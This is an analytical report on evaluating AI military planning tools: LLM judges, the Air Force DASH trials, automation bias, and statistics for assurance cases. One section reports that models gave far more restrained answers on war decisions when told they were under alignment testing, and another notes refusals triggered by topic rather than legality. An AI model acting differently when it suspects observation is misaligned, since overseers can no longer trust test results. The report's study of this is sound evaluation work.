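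A plan can discuss the law at length and still be dangerous. In one scenario, rebels hold a six-story building that shares a courtyard with a crowded maternity hospital. DeepSeek-V3.2 produced a plan to trick them with false radio messages. The plan had a paragraph on proportionality and banned tank fire at the building, but it also ordered snipers to shoot at fuel cans on rebel vehicles, and its "best case" included a vehicle full of fuel and ammunition exploding in the courtyard. This plan would pass a check for whether proportionality is mentioned. Reviewers also have to check whether any part of the plan could cause an explosion beside the hospital.

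Refusals were a poor sign of legal judgment. GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 percent, but Claude's plans were lawful more often. The commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused the equally violent scenarios set in the former Soviet Union. The filters apparently reacted to the topic rather than the legality of the action.

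Li and colleagues also tested how models plan with missing or conflicting information. They scored the tactical quality of each plan from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.84 with complete information, 0.74 with 40 percent of it missing, and 0.48 when conflicting reports replaced 40 percent of it. Models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction. Testers should therefore check that a planning model accounts for uncertainty in a fused picture.

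### When an AI system does the marking

A language model can mark thousands of plans, which few groups of military lawyers have time to do, but its mistakes make the scores less accurate. Li and colleagues tested five models on 27 scenarios that human experts had also marked. With the experts' checklist, the models agreed with the experts 89 percent of the time on average. Without it, agreement fell to 71 percent, and the share of lawful plans the models wrongly marked as violations rose from 6 to 20 percent.

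The opposite error, passing an unlawful plan, is more dangerous. Li and colleagues don't report it directly, but their percentages imply that 13 of the 27 plans were lawful and 14 were not. On that basis, the judges missed about 16 percent of the unlawful plans with the checklist and 37 percent without it. The checklist helps, but a judge that misses one in six unlawful plans will make the models look more law-abiding than they are. The sample is also small, and all five judges were among the models *WARBENCH* tested. *MA-Bench* measured whether judges favored models from their own company and found almost no effect, but *WARBENCH* reports no such check.

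*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that a majority vote among several judges did not reliably improve accuracy, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. Even a fairly strong judge, MiniMax-M2.7, changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the two answers it was comparing, and the weakest judge tested changed 32 percent.

An AI judge may also give inconsistent rulings on the same action. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) studied this using 378 player actions from nine runs of a crisis exercise. For each action, a player states the odds of success, the judge converts them into a target number, and the roll of a 20-sided die determines the outcome. Epstein kept the original die rolls and changed only the judging. In one case, a player claimed a 60 percent chance and rolled a 10. The fixed rules set a target of 9 and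 added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. When Gemini 3.1 Pro was free to set its own target, it set 12, and the same action failed.

When Epstein ran the same judge a second time, 14 to 16 percent of the outcomes changed if the judge could set the target freely, but only 3 to 6 percent changed if it started from the number in the rules and could only adjust the ruling. Switching to another company's model added only about 3 percentage points, a difference too small to be sure of with nine games. The judge's freedom therefore seems to matter more than which of the two models is used.

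Totals can hide these changes. A panel of four AI judges reversed 40 of the 378 outcomes that the fixed rules had produced, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures, but the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. *MA-Bench* may have a similar problem. Its team ran the judge twice on the 190 items that the planners had graded, and the judge's agreement with the planners barely changed. But agreement could stay the same if some verdicts improved and others got worse. To find out, the team would have to count how many individual verdicts changed.

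Epstein also counted how many rulings each conclusion of the exercise depended on. One conclusion depended on 15 rulings, and the number of games that supported it changed every time a judge ran again. Another depended on 190, and its support changed in only one game of one repeat. A legal score that depends on a few scenarios involving hospitals has the same weakness as the first conclusion.

The four judges on the panel made 1,511 individual rulings and never chose "not sure", and wide disagreement among them didn't predict which outcomes would change. Epstein's experiment has no correct answers or human judges, so it measures consistency, not accuracy. The exercise was about an AI security incident, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment with military plans and a rubric. A judge has less freedom with a pass/fail rubric, so its verdicts may well be more stable.

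### Models that behave differently under test

A model may write a different plan when the prompt indicates a test, and even a perfect judge can score only the plan it receives. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate how willing they would be, as a national leader, to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 32 scenarios covered every combination of low and high values for five factors: the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost. Each model answered each scenario ten times with the plain question and ten times with the added sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values", giving 12,800 answers in total.

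The sentence lowered the average willingness score by 13.4 points, from 20.7 to 7.3. Scores fell for all 20 models. The smallest drop was 5 points, for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and the largest was 27, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose score fell almost to zero.

The apparent basis for the models' answers also changed. Without the sentence, the chance of success had the largest effect on the answer for 17 of the 20 models, while with it, civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of answers, civilian deaths had about the same effect as before, and success and public support had much less, so the shift doesn't clearly show greater concern for civilians. A test that records only whether the final recommendation is restrained would not detect these changes.

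The added sentence is unusually blunt, and it also works as an instruction. A human officer told that an exercise will be graded on human values may also plan more cautiously, without intending to deceive anyone. The question is also far simpler than a real plan. The experiment shows that the wording of a test can change its result, but it doesn't show how models behave when they only suspect they are being tested.

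The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which leading models could tell test transcripts from real use much better than chance. Some of the experiments it reviews found that this awareness changes behavior, though the direction varied by model. Another found that adding or removing explicit thoughts about being tested had little effect on open models' answers.

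Current planning tests contain many clues that the model is being tested. *MA-Bench* includes an instruction that the test will discard text beyond 3,000 words "before grading". *WARBENCH* uses names like "Nation C" and ends the scenario with a "decision question". Such clues could greatly affect whether a plan spares a hospital, though they probably have little effect on whether a brief lists seven governments.

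Chupilkin recommends running the same test with and without obvious signs that it is a test. For planning software, testers could write a scenario as a normal staff request, with realistic names and no mention of grading, and compare the resulting plans with those from the version that is obviously a test. They could then change one fact at a time, such as the number of civilians near a target, and check whether the plan changes in the same way in both versions.

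## Trials with military staff

Testers have to try a planning tool with military staff to learn what they will do with its plans, because a plan's score doesn't show this. Staff may approve a bad plan because it reads well, or reject a good one because software wrote it. The best-known trials are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH, which began in Las Vegas in April 2025. In each two-week event, companies and a team of military programmers build planning tools. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft from radar stations or radar planes, then use the tools in simulated combat.

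| Trial | What the software had to do | Who used it |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | List what could be done about an object on the map | US and Canadian battle managers |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Pick the best available weapon for a target | US battle managers |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Build a full plan around a task, with supporting aircraft and timing | US, Canadian and British operators |
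| MASH, May 2026 | Do all three jobs in sequence | US Air Force and Space Force operators |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action | A mixed crew led by a Space Force officer |

### DASH 1

The tools in the first trial had to work out which actions were possible, permitted and desirable. The problems ranged from striking an enemy target to refueling friendly planes, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making*. In the Air Force's official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the crews first went through a combat scenario with their usual tools, then through a similar one with the new software.

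The average decision took a seventh as long with the software. The tools responded to more than twice as many problems as the crews did alone and produced three times as many valid solutions. Colonel Christopher Cannon, who led the program, said that after a week of coding the software's errors were "on par with human error."

Some of this gain may come from practice. By the second scenario, the crews had worked through a similar one and had helped the developers improve the tools. Practice is unlikely to have made them seven times faster, but the Air Force can't separate its effect from the software's. It could have measured both if half of the crews had used the software in the first scenario and the other half in the second.

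### Two accounts of DASH 2

In the second trial, the software had to choose a weapon for a target someone had already identified. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) gives a very favorable account, reporting that the tools responded in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as human-only teams, with accuracy "on par with human performance". Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

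Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force in the program, was more cautious. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes. But some of the software's options would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives his example, in which the software proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Cloud can hide a target from an infrared sensor, so the weapon might not find it.

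Both accounts can be true. The tools could be "on par" with people and still make many errors, since fewer than half of the people's options were valid in the next trial. At the same error rate, a tool that produces far more options also produces far more bad ones. About 70 percent of one company's recommendations were valid, although its developers could have raised this above 90 percent with one change to the algorithm. At 70 percent, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, and an officer who spent ten seconds on each solution would need almost 17 hours. The tools ranked their options, so in practice an officer would look only at the first few. The share of those few that were valid therefore matters most, but the official account doesn't include it.

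General Claude also described the errors as subtle, and Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) points out that this makes them harder for a person to catch. Anyone would reject a plan to send tanks on an air mission, but to reject the infrared weapon, an officer has to know how it finds its target, check the weather there and remember to connect the two.

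The speed figures are inconsistent. Eight seconds against 16 minutes is a 120-fold difference. Breaking Defense compared the time per option and got a 400-fold difference. Colonel John Ohlund, who by then directed the program, gave a figure of only 16-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). If the tools took ten seconds at most, a 16-fold difference means that people needed less than three minutes, but one battle manager told DefenseScoop that the process took about ten minutes without AI. The figures may describe different tasks, or some may include the time people spent choosing.

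DefenseScoop's reporter, who watched part of the trial, noticed that developers often sat next to the battle managers during the 45-minute test runs and that airmen instructed some companies as they ran through the simulation. Both affect the comparison, as does the scenario itself, which included Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers and space systems. A staff sergeant admitted not having the training to make full use of other services' equipment, so the trial partly compared the software with people working outside their field.

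### DASH 3 and the 97 percent

In the third trial, people and tools each produced complete courses of action. For a bomber, this meant choosing a route and adding refueling, surveillance and protection from air defenses. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's options were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the people's. People typically took around 19 minutes, while the tools took less than a minute.

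This result is impressive and shows how much the software can do in a setting that suits it, but it doesn't show that software plans twice as well as an experienced staff. Most of the reasons come from Ohlund's own explanations in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*.

The 97 percent figure is for the best of six companies' tools, while the 48 percent figure is for the human operators in general. Picking the best tool after the trial inflates its score. If six tools were each right 85 percent of the time and judges marked 20 options from each, chance alone would raise the best score to about 94 percent on average. The published accounts give no scores for the other five tools. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the AI output as "about 80% solutions" that made a good starting point.

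The organizers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a drifting Navy ship or investigating a strange radio signal. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The organizers also put the operators under time pressure and had them work on unclassified stand-ins for their usual networks. People and software received the same 20 or so pages of background, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer performance, but the people often forgot or misremembered details. This gives software a real advantage, though a staff in its own headquarters would already know much of the material.

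The winning company had also prepared the data by adjusting every spreadsheet and converting the written guidance into a form its algorithm could use. A trial could give the human crew the same clean, searchable tables to measure how much of the gap comes from the AI rather than the data preparation. In war, somebody would have to repeat this preparation whenever a new source arrived.

Generating courses of action is one of 13 steps that the Air Force lists for developing an executable plan. Ohlund told Breaking Defense that none of the six tools was ready for operational use.

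Ohlund's team saw no hallucinations, meaning invented facts, but in the DASH 2 weather error the software had left out a relevant fact. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating 'Human-in-the-Loop' and 'Human-on-the-Loop'*, the unit's commander called weather data a key focus of DASH 3, but the trial was only a limited test of whether developers had fixed the problem. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so staff announced its effects by hand, for instance by closing an airfield. Coping with a closed airfield doesn't show that a tool will avoid sending an infrared weapon into cloud.

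The share of valid options differs from the chance of a good decision. If a crew draws up three options and each has a 48 percent chance of being valid, independently of the others, 86 percent of its sets will contain at least one valid option. The commander needs only one, as long as someone can identify it. A trial should therefore also score the option that people chose.

### The 2026 trials

In May 2026, the Air Force linked the three functions in a larger trial called MASH. One tool listed possible actions, a second matched weapons or other assets to them, and a third built the full plan. Often, a different company supplied each tool. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said his team completed five or six tasks with the tools, after needing 50 minutes to an hour for one task a week earlier (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*).

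Sochia's account comes from one team, after a week's practice. Henley reports that plans improved markedly in volume and quality during the second week but gives no accuracy figure. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that data analysis was still going on. Accuracy is particularly important in a chain of tools because small error rates add up, as they do across the steps of an AI agent.

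The trial in July 2026 again compared runs with and without the companies' tools. Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, describes software that displayed measurements of each run in real time, so that developers and operators could see whether a tool helped. The rules of engagement changed during the run, which is a good test of whether a plan is updated to match new orders. Elizabeth Frost, who leads the trials for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. Henley gives no results for speed, accuracy or workload.

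Ohlund wants future trials to present problems with no perfect answer. Such problems would be more realistic, but they would make "valid" harder to define, and the judges would need something like the rubrics in *MA-Bench*.

In its accounts of these trials, the Air Force doesn't say how many operators took part, how many options the judges marked, or what rule they used to call an option valid. It also doesn't identify the judges or say whether they knew which plans came from software. Without the number of options, nobody outside the program can work out the margin of error on the 97 percent figure.

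Basic details of a trial are easy to publish, as a small Brazilian study shows. *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations* (Dantas, 2026) reports that three fighter pilots rated the answers of a tool that searches tactical manuals. Each of three language models answered five questions, and the average ratings ranged from 4.00 to 4.40 out of 5. These details let a reader see that the sample was small and that the trial measured the pilots' opinions of the answers, since nobody used the tool to make a decision.

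### What a fair trial would compare

A trial needs results for staff working alone, the tool working alone, and staff working with the tool. The accuracy figures from DASH cover the first two. The Department of War describes a final comparison in DASH 2 between human-only and human-machine performance, but the accuracy published for the tools in DASH 1, 2 and 3 refers to the software's recommendations. The published results do not include how often people using the tools made a correct final decision, which is what a commander most needs to know.

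In *Air Force advances AI tools*, Frost told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams will be able to outperform any person or machine working alone. This may be true, but the article gives no figures to support it. Good tools and good people don't guarantee that result, because a staff can overrule the tool's correct advice or follow its mistakes.

All three groups should face problems of equal difficulty, in random order. Experts who don't know the source of each plan should do the scoring, so any formatting that reveals the source should be removed first. The developers should stay out of the room and leave the software unchanged until the trial ends. In DASH, the developers were in the room and changed the software during the trial because they were there to improve the tools. A company can learn a lot from having its programmers work beside users, but a buyer needs a separate trial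 without the developers.

Trials should measure the time from when the problem arrives until a person approves a plan. If the software takes eight seconds and an officer then needs four minutes to check the result, the team is about four times faster than one that takes 16 minutes without the software. This would still be a large gain, but much smaller than the 120-fold gain calculated from the software's time alone.

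### Measuring reliance

Testers can find out why a team does better or worse than its tool by recording each person's answer before and after seeing the tool's advice. They also need to include wrong advice on purpose, because if the tool is right in every test case, someone who accepts everything without reading it will get a perfect score.

In a hypothetical trial, officers label 200 aircraft as friendly or enemy. The tool's advice is right for 180 and wrong for 20.

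| | Officer's first answer was right | Officer's first answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (180) | 135 cases; officers keep their answer | 45 cases; officers switch in 30 |
| Advice wrong (20) | 15 cases; officers switch in 6 | 5 cases; officers keep their answer |

Before seeing the advice, the officers were right 150 times, or 75 percent of the time. After seeing it, they corrected 30 mistakes and made 6 new ones, which raised their total to 174, or 87 percent. This was still worse than the tool alone, which scored 90 percent.

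The table also shows where the team lost points. The officers switched to the tool's answer in 6 of the 15 cases (40 percent) where they were right and it was wrong, which is a measure of over-reliance, or automation bias. They kept their own answer in 15 of the 45 cases (33 percent) where they were wrong and the tool was right, which is a measure of algorithm aversion. Reporting only the final 87 percent would hide both problems. With perfect judgment about when to trust the tool, the officers would have got 195 right.

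Testers should count the dangerous mistakes separately before deciding which result is better or concluding that the officers should simply obey the tool. The tool's 20 errors might all be airliners labeled as enemy aircraft, while the officers' extra errors might be enemy aircraft that they let pass.

The planted errors should resemble the ones the tool really makes, such as choosing the infrared weapon in cloudy weather or ignoring a ban on artillery near a certain town. They should also be about as common as in real use, because people who see an error in every second recommendation will start to check everything. If errors are rare, the trial has to be longer to provide enough chances to see whether staff catch them.

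Asking for a first answer also makes people think before they see the advice, but in a busy headquarters the recommendation often comes first. A second group should therefore receive the advice immediately. If this group follows wrong advice more often, the before-and-after method has underestimated the problem.

Testers must also check for errors of omission, in which staff fail to act because the software gave no alert. Testers could remove a hospital from the map, or suppress a warning about an approaching aircraft, and see whether staff notice the hospital or aircraft from other information.

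### The West Point experiment

The closest thing to a published military test of this kind is *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), which compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 members of the public. The cadets took part in May 2025. The researchers drew the public sample from a 2022 survey in nine countries, selecting people aged 25 or younger who had attended university.

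Participants had to decide whether a picture showed a friendly or an enemy airplane by checking the taper of the wings and the shape of the wingtips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. They gave an answer, received advice and could then change their answer. The advice came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and the researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested. They randomized whether the advice was right and, as a control, gave no advice in some rounds.

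The main result comes from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the AI's advice. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer 8.3 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and the public 18.2 percent (15.0 to 21.3), after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and performance in practice. The difference between the groups is unlikely to be due to chance. Kahn and colleagues also give lower figures of 3.9 and 9.0 percent, which are shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was right and this mistake was impossible.

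Some cadets had made the same mistake as the AI before they saw its advice, so they had no reason to switch. These figures therefore don't mean that the cadets caught 92 percent of the AI's errors.

The results on aversion are much weaker. Kahn and colleagues report aversion in about 44 percent of rounds for cadets and 45 percent for the public, and conclude that people reject correct advice more often than they accept wrong advice. The 44 percent is probably far too high. The advice was correct in about 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the researchers count 229 cases of aversion. Because the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice planes correctly, they had probably already given the right answer in most of those 229 rounds and had nothing to change. The calculation in the invented trial avoids this problem because it includes only cases in which the first answer was wrong.

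The cadets barely distinguished between AI and human advisers, but they switched nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of good calibration, and trusting a tested system more would be sensible in real life. But the experiment randomized whether the advice was right, so the label did not indicate its accuracy. Labeling a poorly tested system "extensively tested" could make officers follow more of its mistakes.

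The experiment also can't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets were all American, mostly male and much better at the practice task, and they answered three years later, after ChatGPT arrived. Fewer than half of those invited took part. The statistical adjustment covers only some of these differences. Knowledge and experience of AI didn't predict who followed wrong advice, which is some evidence against the idea that a basic course on AI would solve the problem.

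The task also differed from staff work in that it took seconds, had no consequences and involved one person looking at a picture, whereas a planning staff argues for hours over documents. The AI was wrong about half the time, far too often for anyone to buy such a system. This high error rate may have made over-reliance look rarer than it would be in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with tools that are consistently very accurate than with tools whose accuracy varies.

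### Vincennes and Patriot

On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues cite this as an example of aversion. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of its own wrong judgment.

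The US Navy's investigation found that the system's data showed the plane climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship. They may have misread or misheard the data rather than distrusted it. A trial that records only the final decision wouldn't show which of these happened. The difference matters because people who distrust a reliable system need evidence of its reliability, while those who misread it need a better display.

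In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the jet as a radar-homing missile, and the battery's crew accepted the classification and fired. According to the British inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. Press reports have also named over-reliance on AI as a factor in the Minab strike.

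General advice to trust machines more, or less, is of little use to an operator, because more trust in the system might have saved the airliner, while less might have saved the Tornado. Crews need to know when their particular system tends to be wrong. A trial also has to use the unit's real procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that if an organization instructs people to trust software more than the software's accuracy warrants, the organization is at fault, not the individual operator. The Patriot crew's training arguably fits this description.

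Aversion is also hard to identify from a single story. The War Zone mentions a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant, fearing it was dangerous. Whether this was aversion or good sense depends on how reliable the assistant was, which The War Zone doesn't report.

### Review under time pressure

Suppose 50 of a tool's 1,000 recommendations are bad. Reviewers who catch 80 percent of the bad ones let 10 through. If they are rushed and catch only 40 percent, they let 30 through. The software is the same in both cases, so a test of the software alone would not show the difference.

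Suppose a better version of the tool makes only 20 bad recommendations, but the reviewers come to trust it and their catch rate falls from 80 to 40 percent. Then 12 get through, compared with 10 before. A company could truthfully report that it had cut the tool's errors by 60 percent, even though the unit using it made slightly more mistakes. Testers should therefore measure the reviewers' catch rate again after a large improvement in accuracy.

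Reviewers can also reject good recommendations. If they reject 10 percent of the 950 good ones in the first example, they lose 95 usable options to stop 40 bad ones. That may be worthwhile when a mistake would kill civilians, but not when it would only delay a supply truck.

A second reviewer would cut the 10 missed recommendations to 2 only if the two officers' misses were independent. But officers who look at the same screen tend to miss the same things. If the screen shows neither the cloud cover nor the type of sensor in the weapon, both officers will probably approve the infrared weapon.

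Testers can measure the effect of haste by giving similar crews 5, 20 and 40 recommendations an hour, with the same share of planted errors, and plotting the share of errors caught against the number of recommendations per hour. A commander can use the result to judge how many recommendations the staff can properly review. If a careful review takes five minutes, 1,000 recommendations take about 83 hours of work, or roughly one twelve-hour shift for seven officers. With fewer officers, the commander has to limit the number of recommendations or accept less careful reviews.

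### Training and displays

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage users to think critically about the output and verify it independently. For the infrared weapon, the screen could show the weapon's sensor type next to the current cloud cover over the target and ask the officer to confirm the weather before approving the strike. This check takes a few seconds and, unlike a general warning that "AI can make mistakes", shows the officer where to look.

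Explanations are less reliable. According to the same review, explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. In DASH 2, the software often gave reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that this gave the battle managers more confidence. Whether it also helped them reject bad recommendations is unknown. To find out, testers could give two groups the same recommendations, one with reasons and one without, and compare how many planted errors each group catches. Henley presents the operators' move from skepticism to confidence in DASH 3 as a success, but confidence is useful only if it matches the tool's accuracy.

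Narrow tasks may also help people catch mistakes. Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's command-and-control programs, told a conference panel that when uses are restricted, operators still have a good sense of what the result should look like, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. His claim is plausible, but he offered no measurements. In SIGNAL Media, Ohlund describes a move in the other direction, toward having the computer make, sort and prioritize all the recommendations while a person makes only some final decisions. As the computer does more of the work, the person knows less about the options it discarded.

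The evidence for training is weaker than the evidence for display design. The West Point result is encouraging, but every cadet had received the academy's education, so the researchers could not compare cadets with and without it. A better test would randomly assign officers to an ordinary course or to one in which they practice with the tool and see its typical mistakes, such as missed weather limits or outdated database entries. Both groups would then review the same recommendations with planted errors, once right after the course and again six months later, when they have used the tool long enough to expect it to be right.

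## How far test results support a decision to use the system

Someone has to decide whether the results of picture tests, plan scoring and staff trials justify using the system. Engineers can set out the reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides an assurance case into claims, evidence and an argument that links them. Claims state what must be true, evidence is what testers observed, and the argument explains why test results should hold in the field. Richard and colleagues think the argument is the weak part for AI agents.

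### One narrow claim

Tests can check a specific claim, such as that in this region, with these sensors, the tool proposes resupply plans that break a hard limit less than 1 percent of the time, but "the tool is safe and effective" is too broad to test. A hard limit is one that no plan may break, such as the weight a bridge can carry.

*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), which concerns a simulation of UK airspace, adds the context of use to these parts. For the resupply tool, the case might look like this:

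| Part | Resupply tool | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 1 percent of plans break a hard limit | The list of limits leaves out a night curfew |
| Context | Truck convoys, one region, named sensors, one software version | A unit uses the tool to plan helicopter flights |
| Evidence | No broken limits in 300 missions | The checker and the tool share the same wrong bridge data |
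| Argument | The test missions resemble the unit's real ones, and the software hasn't changed | All the tests took place in summer |

The claim covers only bridge limits, so a useless tool could satisfy it. For example, a plan that leaves every truck in the depot exceeds no limit. The case also needs a claim about how often supplies arrive on time.

*LLMs as Judges* (2025), a paper on automatic review of assurance cases, lists specifications, formal reviews and simulations as evidence alongside test results. For example, a code review could confirm that every plan has to pass through the bridge checker before an officer sees it.

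### How many trials a claim needs

If a tool breaks a limit with probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tool that fails in 1 percent of trials therefore has just under a 5 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If a tool does complete 299 trials without a failure, the result rules out a failure rate of 1 percent or more at 95 percent confidence.

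If a system completes n trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, for small failure rates. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 1 percent therefore takes about 300 trials without a failure, and a claim of below 0.1 percent takes about 3,000. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the exact figures as 299 and 2,995.

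One failure raises the number of trials needed for the 1 percent claim from 299 to 473, and two raise it to 628. Testers should fix the number of trials and permitted failures in advance. Otherwise, a developer can adjust the tool after each failure and start again until a version passes. If ten versions all have a true failure rate of 1 percent, the chance that at least one passes a 299-trial test is about 40 percent.

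A test that permits no failures also rejects many good tools. A tool that breaks a limit in 0.5 percent of plans, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of passing 299 trials without a failure. Even a tool with a rate of 0.1 percent fails the test about a quarter of the time. A larger test that allows a few failures is less likely to reject a good tool, but it costs more.

### Why repeated runs are not independent trials

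Because a language model's answers vary, testers may run each of 30 missions ten times. The 300 results should not be counted as 300 independent trials, because runs of the same mission can share an error. If the tool has the wrong weight limit for a bridge on one route, all ten plans for that mission may send a heavy truck over it. If another mission has no bridges, testers learn little more about bridge limits from ten error-free plans than from one.

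Kaur uses a standard correction for this. With m runs per mission and a correlation of ρ between runs of the same mission, the effective number of trials is:

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, the 300 plans are worth about 55 independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 5.5 percent. If all runs of a mission succeed or fail together, there are only 30 trials and the bound is about 10 percent. The correction is approximate, and a careful analysis would model the groups directly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that the usual formulas for confidence intervals can fail on small or clustered test sets.

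*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was three times as large when the calculation accounted for the shared passages. Software such as *evalci* (2026) accounts for such links by resampling whole groups of related answers instead of single answers.

Repeated runs are still useful for measuring how much a tool's plans vary, but they soon stop making the average score much more precise. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the average score by a third. Further answers can never bring the total reduction above two thirds, because the set of questions stays the same.

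A test report must also state what it counts. Kaur points to Anthropic's report on Claude 2, in which four of 328 prompts produced at least one response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The model had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 responses, but the report doesn't state how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore work out the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful. A report on the resupply tool would have the same gap if it gave the number of missions that produced a bad plan but not the number of bad plans.

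### When the test missions differ from the real ones

Even 299 independent trials support the claim only for missions like those in the test. Suppose the tool's plans always break a limit when the route includes a ferry, and never otherwise. If one test mission in a thousand includes a ferry, the tool has a 74 percent chance of passing all 299 trials. If spring floods later close the bridges and a fifth of real missions need a ferry, a fifth of the tool's plans will break a limit.

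Kaur points out that, in general, a test with no failures sets no upper limit on failures in use unless the test cases are linked to real ones. Testers can create this link by drawing missions at random from a unit's recent records. The link weakens when the season, the enemy or the unit's job changes.

Random trials are also an inefficient way to find rare faults. Testers can search for them deliberately, for instance by planning convoys with full loads, closed bridges and almost empty fuel tanks. Suppose a team that searches this way finds a fault in 90 percent of bad tools and reports one in 10 percent of acceptable tools. If the team finds nothing, the odds that the tool is bad fall by a factor of nine. About 440 random trials without a failure would provide equally strong evidence that a tool's failure rate is 0.5 percent rather than 1 percent.

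Kaur's 90 and 10 percent are illustrative, and a real team would have to measure its own values. One way is to give the team a copy of the tool with the fuel check secretly disabled and see whether they notice. Each search counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred attempts, because the team chooses each attempt after seeing the results of earlier ones.

### Errors across a chain of steps

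Small error rates also compound across the Air Force's thirteen steps for developing an executable plan. If the steps are independent and the software gets each one right 97 percent of the time, it gets all thirteen right only about 67 percent of the time (0.97¹³ ≈ 0.67). DefenseScoop describes an Air Force model that divides all of command and control into 52 kinds of decision. Under the same assumptions, the software would get all 52 right about 21 percent of the time.

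These figures aren't forecasts, because a mission may not need every decision and people can catch some errors. The steps may also not be independent. All thirteen could be right as often as 97 percent of the time if the errors at every step occur in the same missions, or as little as 61 percent of the time if each error occurs in a different mission.

For the whole chain to be right 99 percent of the time, each of thirteen independent steps would have to be right about 99.92 percent of the time. Showing this for a single step takes almost 3,900 trials without a failure, or about 50,000 for all thirteen steps. Showing 99 percent reliability by testing the complete chain takes only 299. Developers still need to test the separate steps to learn what to fix, but a decision to use the system should rely mainly on tests of the whole chain.

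### When a simulation counts as evidence

An army can't drive 3,000 convoys to test one claim, so most of the trials will probably be simulated. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) sets requirements for using simulation results in operational testing, which checks whether a system works for its mission under realistic conditions. The simulation must be verified, validated and accredited. Verification checks that the software works as designed, and validation compares its results with the real world. Accreditation is official approval to use the simulation for a particular purpose.

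Suppose a simulation assumes that supply trucks average 40 kilometers per hour, but they average only 30 on muddy roads. A 120-kilometer trip takes three hours in the simulation and four in reality. If the supplies must arrive within three and a half hours, the plan could succeed in all 10,000 simulated runs and fail every time in reality. More runs reduce random error but not systematic error like this, so the manual requires a separate estimate of each.

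Testers must not validate a simulation with the data used to build it. If developers set the simulation's truck speed using last summer's convoy records, the simulation will match those records, so testers need records from other convoys to check it. They should also collect real data across the conditions they plan to simulate. Where no real data exist, the report on the simulation must describe the results as limited, and the simulation might not qualify for accreditation.

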